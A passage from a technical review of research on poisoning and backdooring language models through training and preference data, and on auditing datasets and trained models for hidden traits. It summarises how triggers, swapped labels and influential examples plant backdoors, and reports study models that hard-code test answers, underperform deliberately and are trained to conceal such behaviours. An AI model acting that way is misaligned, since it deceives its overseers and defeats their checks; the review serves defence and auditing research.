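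This argument doesn't explain why 100 documents failed, since gibberish followed the trigger every time in those runs too. The minimum number of poisoned documents probably comes from the training process. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into each batch (the group of examples that a model processes in one step), they needed more in total. They suspect the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. With a higher learning rate, which makes each step larger, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples instead of 90.

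Clean data can weaken a backdoor if it opposes the behaviour. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned the German backdoor from 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. Thousands of unrelated examples had not prevented the backdoor, but further training on about 100 German questions with English answers brought its success rate below 30%.

The opposing examples had the advantage of coming last. In Llama, even unrelated clean data eventually brought the success rate close to zero when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning. So the result doesn't show how well 100 opposing examples would work if a developer mixed them in with the poisoned ones.

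### Preference pairs with and without a trigger

Research on preference data had already found a large difference between backdoors and general changes in behaviour. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compared the two under DPO in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* They used 42,537 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and swapped the chosen and rejected labels in some of them, which taught the model to prefer harmful answers. For the backdoor, they also added a trigger to the prompts. They chose the pairs to poison either at random or by their estimated influence on training.

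| Type of change | Pairs picked at random | Pairs picked for influence |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels with a trigger | 4% to 5% | 0.5% |
| Swapped labels without a trigger | 50% | 25% |

The two shares in each row had about the same effect. The effect differed between rows, because even randomly picked pairs with a trigger had a larger effect than influential pairs without one. A share of 0.5% is about 212 pairs, and 25% is more than 10,000.

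When half the labels are swapped at random, the dataset no longer favors harmless answers on average. So without a trigger, the swapped pairs had to cancel the clean ones almost one for one, whereas a trigger left them much less to cancel.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that a 2023 attack by Rando and Tramèr had to poison at least 4% of the data to plant a backdoor in a model trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Choosing the pairs with the largest differences in reward did not make that attack more efficient, but choosing influential pairs made the attack on DPO about ten times as efficient.

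A theorem in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds an exact account of what a swapped label does in a simple case. It assumes that the model's log-probabilities are linear in the weights that training changes, as in the log-linear theory behind LLS. Let Δφ be the difference between the feature lists of the chosen and the rejected response. Under DPO, the original pair pushes the weights by

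βσ(−βρ)Δφ

and the same pair with swapped labels pushes them by

−βσ(βρ)Δφ

Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the swap changes the push by −βΔφ. This change is constant throughout training, even though the two pushes vary.

The effects of several swaps on a training step therefore add up exactly. One swap with a long arrow changes the step as much as ten swaps whose arrows are a tenth as long and point the same way, while swaps in unrelated directions mostly cancel. Under the theorem, neither using few examples nor using many has an inherent advantage. The theorem also holds for reward models that are linear in their features, but in other language models the change a swap makes to the step generally depends on the current weights.

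Which examples an attacker chooses also matters. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that an attacker who adds new pairs may need a large number of them, and that more recent work has found that a small set of strategically chosen label flips can be enough.

The constant β may affect marked and faint examples differently. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller β made a backdoor stronger, whereas Feng and colleagues found that a larger β passed on more of the trait in LLS pairs. Both results fit Feng and colleagues' idea that a constrained student relies more on what the pairs share, but the experiments differ in many other ways that could explain the contrast. If β does affect the two kinds of examples in opposite ways, a developer who raises it to guard against a few poisoned pairs could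 make the model more sensitive to a diffuse signal.

### How the effect grows with the poisoned share

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models on poisoned preference data. In one set of experiments, they altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular company, politician or political topic. Average success ranged from less than 1% in one model to 82% in another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. Without the trigger, the models mostly stayed within two percentage points of clean ones.

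They then varied the poisoned share between 0.01% and 5% for three of the models and fitted an equation to the results. For mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B, it was

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is how often the model mentions Tesla and r is the poisoned share as a fraction. Each additional percentage point multiplies f by about 4.2. The equation predicts mentions in 0.06% of answers with no poisoned data, 0.07% at a share of 0.1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

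Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour. But in this case their equation predicts almost no effect when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. The exact form of the relationship is also doubtful. For mentions of Trump by the same model, the fitted equation predicts an impossible rate of about 190% when 3% of the data is poisoned. The footnote to their chart also describes both axes as logarithmic, and a straight line on such a chart would mean a power law. The safer conclusion is that the effect grows with the amount of poisoned data.

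The choice of trigger helps explain why these backdoors needed so much more data than a few hundred documents in a huge corpus. The main trigger was a common sentence that people might well use in ordinary prompts, and it led Llama 3 8B to mention Tesla in about 6% of its answers. Some phrases that didn't fit the conversation raised that to more than 90% with the same share of poisoned data. One would expect this difference if clean examples weaken a trigger that resembles them.

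Neither study of preference data can separate the share of poisoned examples from their number, because both changed the share in a dataset of fixed size. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately and found that a covert trait's strength followed the share, so 2,000 poisoned examples in 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. This makes sense for a general trait, which can show in the answer to almost any question. Most clean answers therefore provide some evidence against the trait, and doubling the clean data doubles that evidence.

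### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to a model's answers in general. Its best-known cause is fine-tuning on insecure code, which Cloud and colleagues used to make a misaligned teacher. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested how much insecure code is needed to cause it by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed in various proportions with helpful answers to ordinary chat prompts.

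They then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. They asked each question with and without a cue, a system prompt that requested the answer in a programming format. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the questions and three training runs.

| Insecure code in the mixture | Cue | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | No | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
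| 20% | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |

With the cue, some misalignment appeared even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data, but without it, the models did not become broadly misaligned even at 90%.

Whatever the mixture, every request for code in the training data received an insecure answer, so such a request works much like an unplanned trigger. An ordinary question resembles the chat examples, which were all good. A small amount of clean data can outweigh a large amount of bad data in the situations the clean data covers.

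The match isn't perfect, because GPT-4.1's rate grew with the share of bad data, which a pure trigger effect wouldn't do. On some individual questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and this pattern appeared again when Dubiński and colleagues trained additional models.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which the good and bad examples had the same form. They trained models on recipes in which the fish dishes were harmful and all the others were normal. With 10% to 30% harmful recipes, the models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, some answers were misaligned. In the three examples they report for GPT-4o trained with 20% harmful recipes, the misalignment rates ranged from 1.4% to 8.7%.

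Adding the clean data afterwards didn't solve the problem either. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples could pass the standard test but still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained a code-related cue.

A model can apparently learn to tie misaligned behavior to a trigger without any clean examples for contrast. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained on medical data with a trigger gave misaligned answers 18.5% to 22.8% of the time with the trigger and at most 0.5% of the time without it. This held at every proportion of benign data tested, including none.

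Dilution doesn't always work this well. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated chat data to harmful financial, medical or sports data reduced misalignment only slightly in some cases and never eliminated it. The kind of harmful data mattered far more than whether it was diluted. Bad advice may resemble ordinary chat too closely for the model to treat it as a special case. The fish recipes are evidence against this explanation, because the model distinguished them from the good recipes even though they differed only in subject.

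### Two votes that changed a ranking

A few examples can also decide an outcome that was nearly tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. These leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models. The researchers estimated which votes most influenced the ranking, removed them and recalculated the scores.

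Removing two of 57,477 votes from a Chatbot Arena dataset changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4. In the two removed votes, the second-place version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Like DPO, the Bradley–Terry model gives more weight to results that it fits badly, so unexpected losses have more influence than ordinary ones. A loss to an equal opponent has a weight of 0.5, and a loss that had only a 10% chance has a weight of 0.9.

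The reversal happened mainly because the two versions had almost equal scores. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were generally more fragile where the gap was smaller. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 expert votes to change the leader. They also searched for the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, whereas removing two votes at random would hardly ever matter.

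This result is about a ranking, not a trained language model. Removing the two upsets probably barely changed the scores, because the other 57,475 votes still determined them. A reward model trained on the same votes would therefore change very little, even though the top of the ranking changed.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to test attacks that alter 1% of the training images to make a classifier mislabel one chosen picture. The attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on pictures that classifiers trained on unaltered images had often got wrong during training. On pictures that those classifiers had reliably got right, the success rate was as low as 47.28% for some of the wrong labels.

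The altered images kept their correct labels, and people couldn't see the changes. About 500 such images among 50,000 were often enough to change a single prediction, so a small number of examples can be influential without being conspicuous.

### When few examples win and when many do

The outcome depends on how strongly the unwanted examples influence the model in a given situation, compared with the clean examples that apply there. Suppose a preference dataset has 100,000 pairs, and an annotator swaps the labels on all 200 pairs about one obscure medicine. In the other 99,800 pairs, a biased judge picks the more flattering answer 52% of the time.

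The 200 pairs would largely determine what the model learns about that medicine, because no clean pair contradicts them, but they would have little effect on its other answers. The judge's bias would make the model slightly more flattering in general, and developers would find it hard to cancel with a few good examples. If flattering answers win 52% of comparisons, they win about 4,000 more than they lose. Each of 200 pairs rewarding frankness would have to count about 20 times as much as an ordinary pair to offset that.

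Differences in strength that large are plausible. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned its language-switching backdoor from 50 to 90 explicit examples. The students in *Beyond Owls* learned a similar one from about 90,000 number lists, with the help of soft labels, and it worked only 23.5% of the time. The models and triggers differed, but the comparison suggests that one explicit example can have as much effect as a thousand or more faint ones. None of these experiments trained a model on many faint examples and a few salient ones that pushed it in opposite directions, so the ratio at which one group outweighs the other in real preference data is unknown.

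The effect of a faint signal also depends on how close the model is to changing its answer. An increase of 0.1 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to about 52.5%, but a probability of 1% only to about 1.1%. If a model always gives its most probable answer, the same small shift can reverse a near tie but leaves a confident answer unchanged. A weak bias from thousands of pairs would therefore show most clearly on questions where the model was already undecided.

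## Testing a dataset before training

A weak bias is easy to miss in a trained model, so developers have good reason to look for it in the data before they train. They can check examples one at a time or compute a statistic over all of them. A weak bias across tens of thousands of preference pairs is fairly easy to detect if the auditor knows which trait to measure and what clean data looks like, but auditors often know neither.

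### Why checks on single examples miss it

An item-level filter checks each training example separately. In the first section's made-up dataset, trait scores have a mean of 0 in clean data and 0.05 in contaminated data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A filter with access to those scores that flagged every pair above the 99th percentile of clean data would flag about 114 of 10,000 contaminated pairs and 100 of 10,000 clean ones.

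Such a filter would still be useful, because the highest-scoring pairs contribute most to the lean toward the trait. Dropping the top 200 or so would cancel the whole lean, even though those pairs look just like high-scoring pairs in clean data. But real filters don't have these scores. They check a text's content, which in number lists and LLS pairs has little to do with the trait.

The connection may depend on accidental features of one model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* tested this by adding random noise to the weights of a model that served as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. The noise should have weakened it if the numbers carried the trait through real associations, such as cats and their nine lives. The test covered only one kind of noise and two fairly small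 models, but it suggests that a filter built on a different model might detect nothing unusual in the lists.

People also miss hidden changes. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 poisoning attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the images that the attacker had altered without changing the label.

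Filtering smaller pieces of text doesn't solve the problem. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of a Llama model's training prompts, then tried to keep the model from learning them. Removing the individual tokens that seemed to carry a trait worked less well than changing the training signal as a whole. The researchers attribute this to how broad most of the traits were. (One trait, a habit of bringing up goblins, did depend on particular words.)

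Another option is to compare each example with the rest of the dataset, as *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does for image–caption pairs. Its premise is that a small group of poisoned pairs has to push training in a common direction, which may leave traces across the dataset. One of its six measures is how often a phrase from the caption recurs elsewhere, and another is whether similar images have similar captions. Across 19 attack setups, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, without information about the attack or the amount of poison. It failed against some attackers who adapted to it, and it also removed data from datasets that contained no poison. It is designed for a small poisoned group within a much larger clean dataset, whereas a biased judge may slightly skew every preference pair.

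### Averaging a trait score over the dataset

A dataset-level test compares the average trait score of all the examples with the average in clean data:

z = √n × (m − m₀) / s

Here n is the number of pairs, m their average score, m₀ the average in clean data and s the standard deviation of the scores. For a lean of 0.05 standard deviations, z is 0.05√n on average, which reaches 3 at 3,600 pairs. Because z varies by chance, it would exceed a threshold of 3 in only half of contaminated datasets of that size, and in about one in 740 clean ones.

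An auditor who tests for more traits gets more false alarms. With 1,000 candidate traits, a clean dataset would exceed z = 3 on more than one trait on average. Raising the threshold to 3.89 keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The table shows how many pairs the auditor needs at that threshold.

| Traits tested | Chance of any false alarm in clean data | Pairs needed to detect the lean half the time | Pairs needed to detect it 90% of the time |
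|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 3,600 | 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6,050 | 10,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 8,800 | 14,300 |

Testing many traits takes relatively few extra pairs because the threshold rises very slowly with the number of traits. With a million traits and a 5% chance of any false alarm, 11,350 pairs would be enough to detect a lean of 0.05 half the time. The size of the lean matters much more. A lean of 0.01 needs 25 times as many pairs as a lean of 0.05, or 90,000 for a single trait.

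All these figures assume that the scores are independent. If they had a correlation of 0.01, as in the first section's example of shared errors, the average would vary by about 0.1 from one clean dataset to another, however large the datasets were, so a lean of 0.05 would not stand out.

### Finding a clean reference

The figure of 3,600 also assumes that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. If the auditor estimates it from a clean sample as large as the dataset, both averages have sampling error, and each set needs 7,200 pairs. With only 1,000 clean pairs, the estimated clean average has a standard error of about 0.03, so even unlimited suspect data would give a z of only about 1.6.

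A reference set of verified clean data is expensive to build, and even slight contamination can make it useless. Han and colleagues report that existing defences for image datasets assume access to between 100 and 10,000 verified examples. Zeng and colleagues found that five such defences stopped working once less than 1% of the reference set was poisoned. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 made the results worse than random selection. A test that compares averages would tolerate one bad example, but it would fail if the same biased judge had labelled both the dataset and the reference set, because the two averages would match.

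SAGE, Han and colleagues' method, also uses a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. In tests on CIFAR-10 with attacks that need no trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data. This approach doesn't work for a diffuse signal, because an expert can't confirm any single pair as contaminated. But Han and colleagues also found that the spread of the clean examples across classes mattered more than their number, so a clean reference for preference data probably has to match the dataset's mix of subjects.

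A poorly matched reference can cause a false alarm, and more data makes that alarm look more certain. In the evil-ruler experiment, about 43% of the 660,355 pairs had positive scores. That is more than 100 standard errors below 50%, but it is not a sign of tampering, since people presumably prefer answers that sound less like a tyrant.

An auditor who suspects a biased judge could have an unrelated judge relabel a sample of the same pairs. The subjects and wording would match exactly, so any difference in the average would come from the labels. This wouldn't reveal a bias that both judges share, or one in the responses.

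### Tests for a trait the auditor can name

An auditor could use the LLS score, which measures how much a trait's system prompt shifts a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one, and average it over all the pairs. The scoring model should be closely related to the student, because LLS worked much less well between model families. The method is also slow for long lists of traits, because the model has to process both responses again for each new system prompt. Testing 1,000 traits on 6,050 pairs takes about 12 million runs.

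Projecting the data onto a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait, costs much less. Bhalla and colleagues built vectors of this kind by having GPT-4.1-mini answer the same prompts with and without a trait, then taking the average difference in their model's activations. They used them both to produce a trait and to detect it. For a preference dataset, the average score would be

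T = average of ⟨h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l), v⟩

where h is the model's activation on a response, v is the persona vector, and the average runs over all pairs. The average of these inner products equals the inner product of v with the average activation difference. An auditor therefore has to run the model over the dataset only once, and can then compute the average score for each further trait almost for free.

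Comparing a model's activations on different datasets can miss what it would learn from training on them, because activations on a text mostly reflect its content. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe compared an untrained model's average activations on 512 number lists from a teacher steered toward an animal and 512 from an unbiased model. The difference didn't resemble the animal's vector. They also computed the average gradient on the steered teacher's lists, which shows how the activations would have to change to make those lists more probable. This did resemble the right animal's vector, clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama.

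If a cat vector made a list of numbers slightly more probable, the gradient on that list contains a component of the vector, even if reading the list activates nothing related to cats in the model. Chen and colleagues found that this early gradient is only loosely aligned with the teacher's vector. The average gradient is close to zero on lists that the unbiased model writes itself, which gives the test a natural baseline that is missing for preference data from other sources.

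The gradient test worked only for steered teachers. When the teacher got its preference from a system prompt, neither gradients nor activations revealed the animal. Even for steered teachers, the resemblance was too weak for anyone to read the animal's name from the gradient. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they would probably not have identified the signal without the right vectors to compare it with.

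Their negative results don't rule out activation tests in general. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites *From Data to Behavior* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) as an example of looking for subliminal signals in a dataset's average activations. Bhalla and colleagues found that, in ordinary preference data, activations also predict a good deal when the chosen responses openly express a concept.

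The choice of vector could matter too. Blank and colleagues used a vector that captured the effect of the system prompt itself, and the gradient on a prompted teacher's lists did have a small component along it. An auditor who tests for the right trait with the wrong vector could therefore miss the signal.

### Recovering the teacher's steering vector

An auditor with no particular trait in mind can try to reconstruct whatever biased the teacher. Morgulis and Hewitt recovered the vectors of steered teachers by training only a single added vector, a setup that Chen and colleagues later borrowed. Hu and colleagues note that this worked whether or not students picked up the trait. An auditor would need the dataset and the model that the teacher was built on.

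The auditor then has to interpret the vector, for example by adding it to the model and reading its answers, or by checking which words it makes more probable. Hadley and Gultepe trained such vectors on 30,000 lists for each animal. On data from steered teachers, the vectors changed the model's animal preference more than LoRA fine-tuning did, and the words they made most probable were clearly related to the animal.

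Hadley and Gultepe made these tests somewhat easier for the auditor by training each vector at the layer where they had steered the teacher, which an outsider wouldn't know. The method also failed on lists from their prompted teachers. Without the teacher's soft labels, which an auditor rarely has, it needs far more data.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

Hu and colleagues looked for a system prompt instead of a vector, which has the advantage that a person can read the result. They start from the average loss of a model on the teacher's data when given some system prompt s. If the teacher's own prompt was s*, this loss is

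L(s) = H + KL(s* ‖ s)

H is the entropy of the teacher's answers and doesn't depend on s. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities under s* differ from those under s. Its minimum is zero, reached only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest possible loss. Hu and colleagues show that under mild conditions no other prompt achieves the same loss. These results hold for the average over unlimited data, but a real dataset is a finite, filtered sample.

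Finding the best prompt among all possible texts is very hard, so their method, SALVE, does it approximately. The inputs are the dataset and the untrained model, and the search has three steps:

1. Replace the system prompt with 128 trainable vectors, known as a soft prompt, and adjust them until the data is as probable as possible. The model's weights stay frozen.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it puts the soft prompt into words.
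3. Build the answer sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, try 16 continuations of each of the four best partial prompts, score them on 256 training examples, and keep the best four.

The researchers tested this on 10,000 number lists from each of four Qwen teachers, which had been prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. When they gave the recovered prompts to the untrained model, it chose that animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the teacher's own prompt and about 5% with Qwen's default prompt.

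Seven other ways of searching for a prompt never named the animal. LARGO, an earlier method that also asks the model to put a soft prompt into words, named it in 7 of 20 runs. Some of the failed searches found prompts that made the lists more probable, but those prompts were gibberish. A prompt can therefore fit the data fairly well and still be useless to an auditor.

Real datasets mix material from many sources, so the researchers also replaced some of the biased lists with neutral ones. SALVE began to name the animal at about the same proportion of biased lists at which students began to prefer it. This is the most useful result for a developer, because it suggests the method detects the signal when there is enough of it to change students' preferences. The result is based on one Qwen model, four animals and four SALVE runs per mixture.

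SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher was steered. In roughly a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but chose another that fitted the data better. A single prompt may not express everything a steering vector does. Vector recovery can also fail when the teacher was prompted, so an auditor who doesn't know how the bias arose would want to try both prompt and vector recovery.

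### Prompt recovery on preference pairs

Hu and colleagues also ran SALVE on preference data, with the DPO loss as the measure of fit. The data consisted of 25,000 pairs that LLS, run with a small OLMo model, had selected from 740,000 to transmit either sycophancy or misalignment. They ran the search three times with each of five student models. An AI auditor then used each recovered prompt to list five ways training might change the model, and a separate AI judge checked whether any of them matched the trait.

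For almost all the students, at least one of the three recovered prompts scored well. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs nearly always scored close to zero. On the misalignment data, the small OLMo model produced a prompt about a malevolent AI that wants people to suffer.

Some of the other prompts would not have helped an auditor. On the sycophancy data, one Llama run produced a prompt in which a friend recommends a film, and one Qwen run produced a request for a playful tone. Another prompt contained a promise never to say anything negative about people, followed by criticism of carbs. The model invents some of this text, so an auditor would have to repeat the search and treat the results as leads to check.

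Every pair in these sets came from the top 3.4% of candidates, cut to 20 tokens. The results don't show whether SALVE could detect the much weaker bias of an ordinary judge. Hu and colleagues expect that messier datasets, in which several influences compete, will need more than one prompt.

### Looking for what several datasets share

If one teacher wrote several datasets for different tasks, its hidden trait should affect all of them in much the same way, while the skills they teach should vary. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, uses this difference. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the same model on each dataset and compares how the weights changed. This requires some trial training, but the developer can do it before training the final model.

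Let Δ_j be the change in weights from dataset j, Δ̄ the average change, and S the matrix that describes how the changes vary around that average. The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

The average Δ̄ contains the trait, but also a larger component of shared skills. Multiplying by S⁻¹ scales down the directions on which the datasets disagree. To measure that disagreement, Egan and colleagues define the inconsistency of a direction as

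ρ = variance / mean²

where both are taken over the amounts by which the datasets move the model in that direction. If the trait has an inconsistency of at most ρ₁ and every shared skill at least ρ₂, they prove that the share of the estimate (in squared length) that points away from the trait is at most (ρ₁/ρ₂)², plus small error terms. Suppose the trait's effect varies by 10% of its mean and the skills' effects by 50%. Then ρ₁ is 0.01, ρ₂ is 0.25, and the bound is 0.16%.

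The researchers tested STIFLE on a Qwen model with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, code, lists of names and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the held-out student. In every task, they could suppress the animal preference this way without harming performance.

To find out what an unknown direction means, an auditor can change the weights much further along it. At high settings, the model mentioned the animal even when answering questions such as what the capital of France is. At still higher settings, it produced nonsense. The model mentioned the animal even though these settings push it in the opposite direction to its training, perhaps because the estimate captures the subject more than the attitude, as some number-list experiments also suggested. The researchers measured how often the model mentioned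 an animal they already knew, so the experiment doesn't show how often an auditor could identify an unknown one.

STIFLE returns a direction whether or not there is a hidden trait. The theorem also assumes that the tasks don't require the trait and that the trait has a similar effect in every dataset. A backdoor might not meet the second condition, and Egan and colleagues leave that case for future work. The natural equivalent for preference data would be several datasets labelled by the same judge, but their experiments used only teachers that write the responses.

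### Describing what preference pairs reward

Another approach is to describe what the chosen responses have more of than the rejected ones, and let a person decide which differences are unwanted. Sharma and colleagues did this with 23 features they picked in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) presents a later tool for describing preference data.

Bhalla and colleagues take their features from the model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request. They group features that tend to be active together, and group the preference pairs by which concepts appear in either response, regardless of which response won. For each pair and feature, they record +1 if the feature is active only in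 the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over a group of features gives a score u, and they compute

D = (average u inside a group of pairs) − (average u outside it)

A large positive D means the labels favour that concept more in these pairs than elsewhere. To guard against chance findings, they split the data in half and keep only results with the same sign in both halves. A language model then writes a short description of each group for a person to check.

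Subtracting the outside average accounts for the possibility that chosen responses are longer in general and so activate more features. But it also removes any lean that is equally strong throughout the dataset, which a consistently biased judge might produce. To find such a lean, an auditor has to compare the average before subtraction with a clean reference.

Bhalla and colleagues also have a version that starts from the prompts. If refusals are more common in chosen responses, this version can help show whether the dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or harmless ones.

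### Forecasting a model's behaviour

Bhalla and colleagues then tested whether these descriptions predict the effects of training. They trained a Llama model with DPO on Dolci, an open preference dataset, and compared how it answered Dolci prompts before and after training. The differences between chosen and rejected responses explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed (an R² of 0.9). For the version that starts from the prompts, R² was 0.58. The researchers say the lower figure is to be expected because a single kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

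Some of the changes predicted from the data were unwelcome. One was that the model would refuse less often, and after DPO it did score lower on a safety test. It also went along with speculative physics claims more often and put more links in its answers on sensitive topics.

This record is much better than that of the machine-learning researchers who tried to guess the effects of Ye and colleagues' datasets, but the tasks are hardly comparable. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with surprising effects, whereas Bhalla and colleagues used an ordinary dataset and tested the model on the same kinds of prompts it had trained on. Bhalla and colleagues' method also depends on concepts that are active when the model processes the responses, so it could miss a trait that activates no related concept, as in the activation tests on number lists.

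A forecast also has to account for the training method, because the same data can have different effects under different methods. SALVE recovered the animal from number lists that barely changed two Llama students under the usual LoRA training. The preference for the animal did appear when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt during both training and testing, and also when they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that converts tokens into vectors. A developer who had tested those lists only with the usual training would have considered them harmless.

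## Auditing the trained model and preventing transfer

An auditor may still be able to detect a trait in the trained model even if every check on the data missed it. The auditor can look for changes that training made to the model without knowing which examples caused them.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder and colleagues, uses this for an audit that doesn't need the training data. The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random web texts and computed

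δ_j = average of [h_ft,j − h_base,j]

where h is the middle layer's activation at token j, for each of the first five tokens. They interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt to see which words it made probable, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the training taught.

An AI agent built on GPT-5 received both results, sent up to five prompts to each model, and described what it thought the fine-tuning was for. It got the broad purpose right for 30 of 33 models (91%), while the best agent without δ was right for 39%, even with 50 prompts. On the details, the agent with δ scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models, and the agent without it did so for 1%.

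Only one of the 33 models, a Qwen model trained on a cat-loving teacher's number lists, had learned from a diffuse signal. The agent identified its preference for cats without sending any prompts. So a signal that nobody can see in the lists can be easy to detect in the model, as one would expect if thousands of lists push the student in one direction. The other models had been trained on invented documents containing false facts, harmful advice or a word-guessing game, all of which a reader could find in the data.

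The trace may be much weaker in a model trained on ordinary preference data. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training. They attribute the clear traces to overfitting, since a model can lower its loss by constantly representing a theme that all its training examples share. When they removed the change along δ, the models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text. A judge's bias might also affect every pair, but it would compete with everything else the model learns from the pairs.

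### Auditing agents and models that describe themselves

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to compare auditing tools. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained half of the models on 3,000 example conversations showing the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to disclose the behaviour.

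An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. Its success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool, which has the model continue many automatically generated passages of plain text.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Preference pairs, like conversations, show a behaviour without describing it, so the conversation-trained models are probably the closer comparison for models trained on preference data.

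The investigator sometimes had the right evidence and still failed. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers, one tool pointed to features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about coding and puzzles.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to get the models to describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single LoRA adapter A to minimise the average of

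−log p(description of behaviour i | question, M + Δ_i + A)

where M is the original model and Δ_i the change that gave copy i its behaviour. Only A changes during this training. Because the same adapter has to work on every copy, its reports have to depend on Δ_i. A round of DPO then rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. To audit another fine-tuned version of the same model, one adds the adapter and asks about unusual behaviour.

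The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues' figure of 58.0% would reduce the lead to about one point. The adapter also helped detect a fine-tuning attack that hides harmful requests and answers in a cipher. One of five guesses was right in 57.8% of trials, although the adapter had not been trained on encrypted text.

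Adapters also give many false alarms. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapters were trained on, they tend to report one anyway. In a test for deliberate underperformance, the adapter reported it or something like it in 33.0% of its answers about two models that deliberately underperformed, and in 15.8% of its answers about similar models that didn't.

| Method | Models tested | Success rate | Diffuse signals tested |
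|---|---|---|---|
| Activation comparison | 33 | 91% (broad purpose) | One model trained on number lists |
| Investigator with chat only | 56 | 35.5% | None |
| Investigator with the best AuditBench tool | 56 | 58.0% | None |
| Investigator with an introspection adapter | 56 | 59% | None |

The 91% isn't comparable with the other rates because the models and the grading differed. Some of the models used to train the adapter came closer to having a diffuse signal, since only 6% to 15% of their examples showed the behaviour, but each of those examples showed it openly. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to audit than the ones they planted.

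### Where in the model the trait is carried

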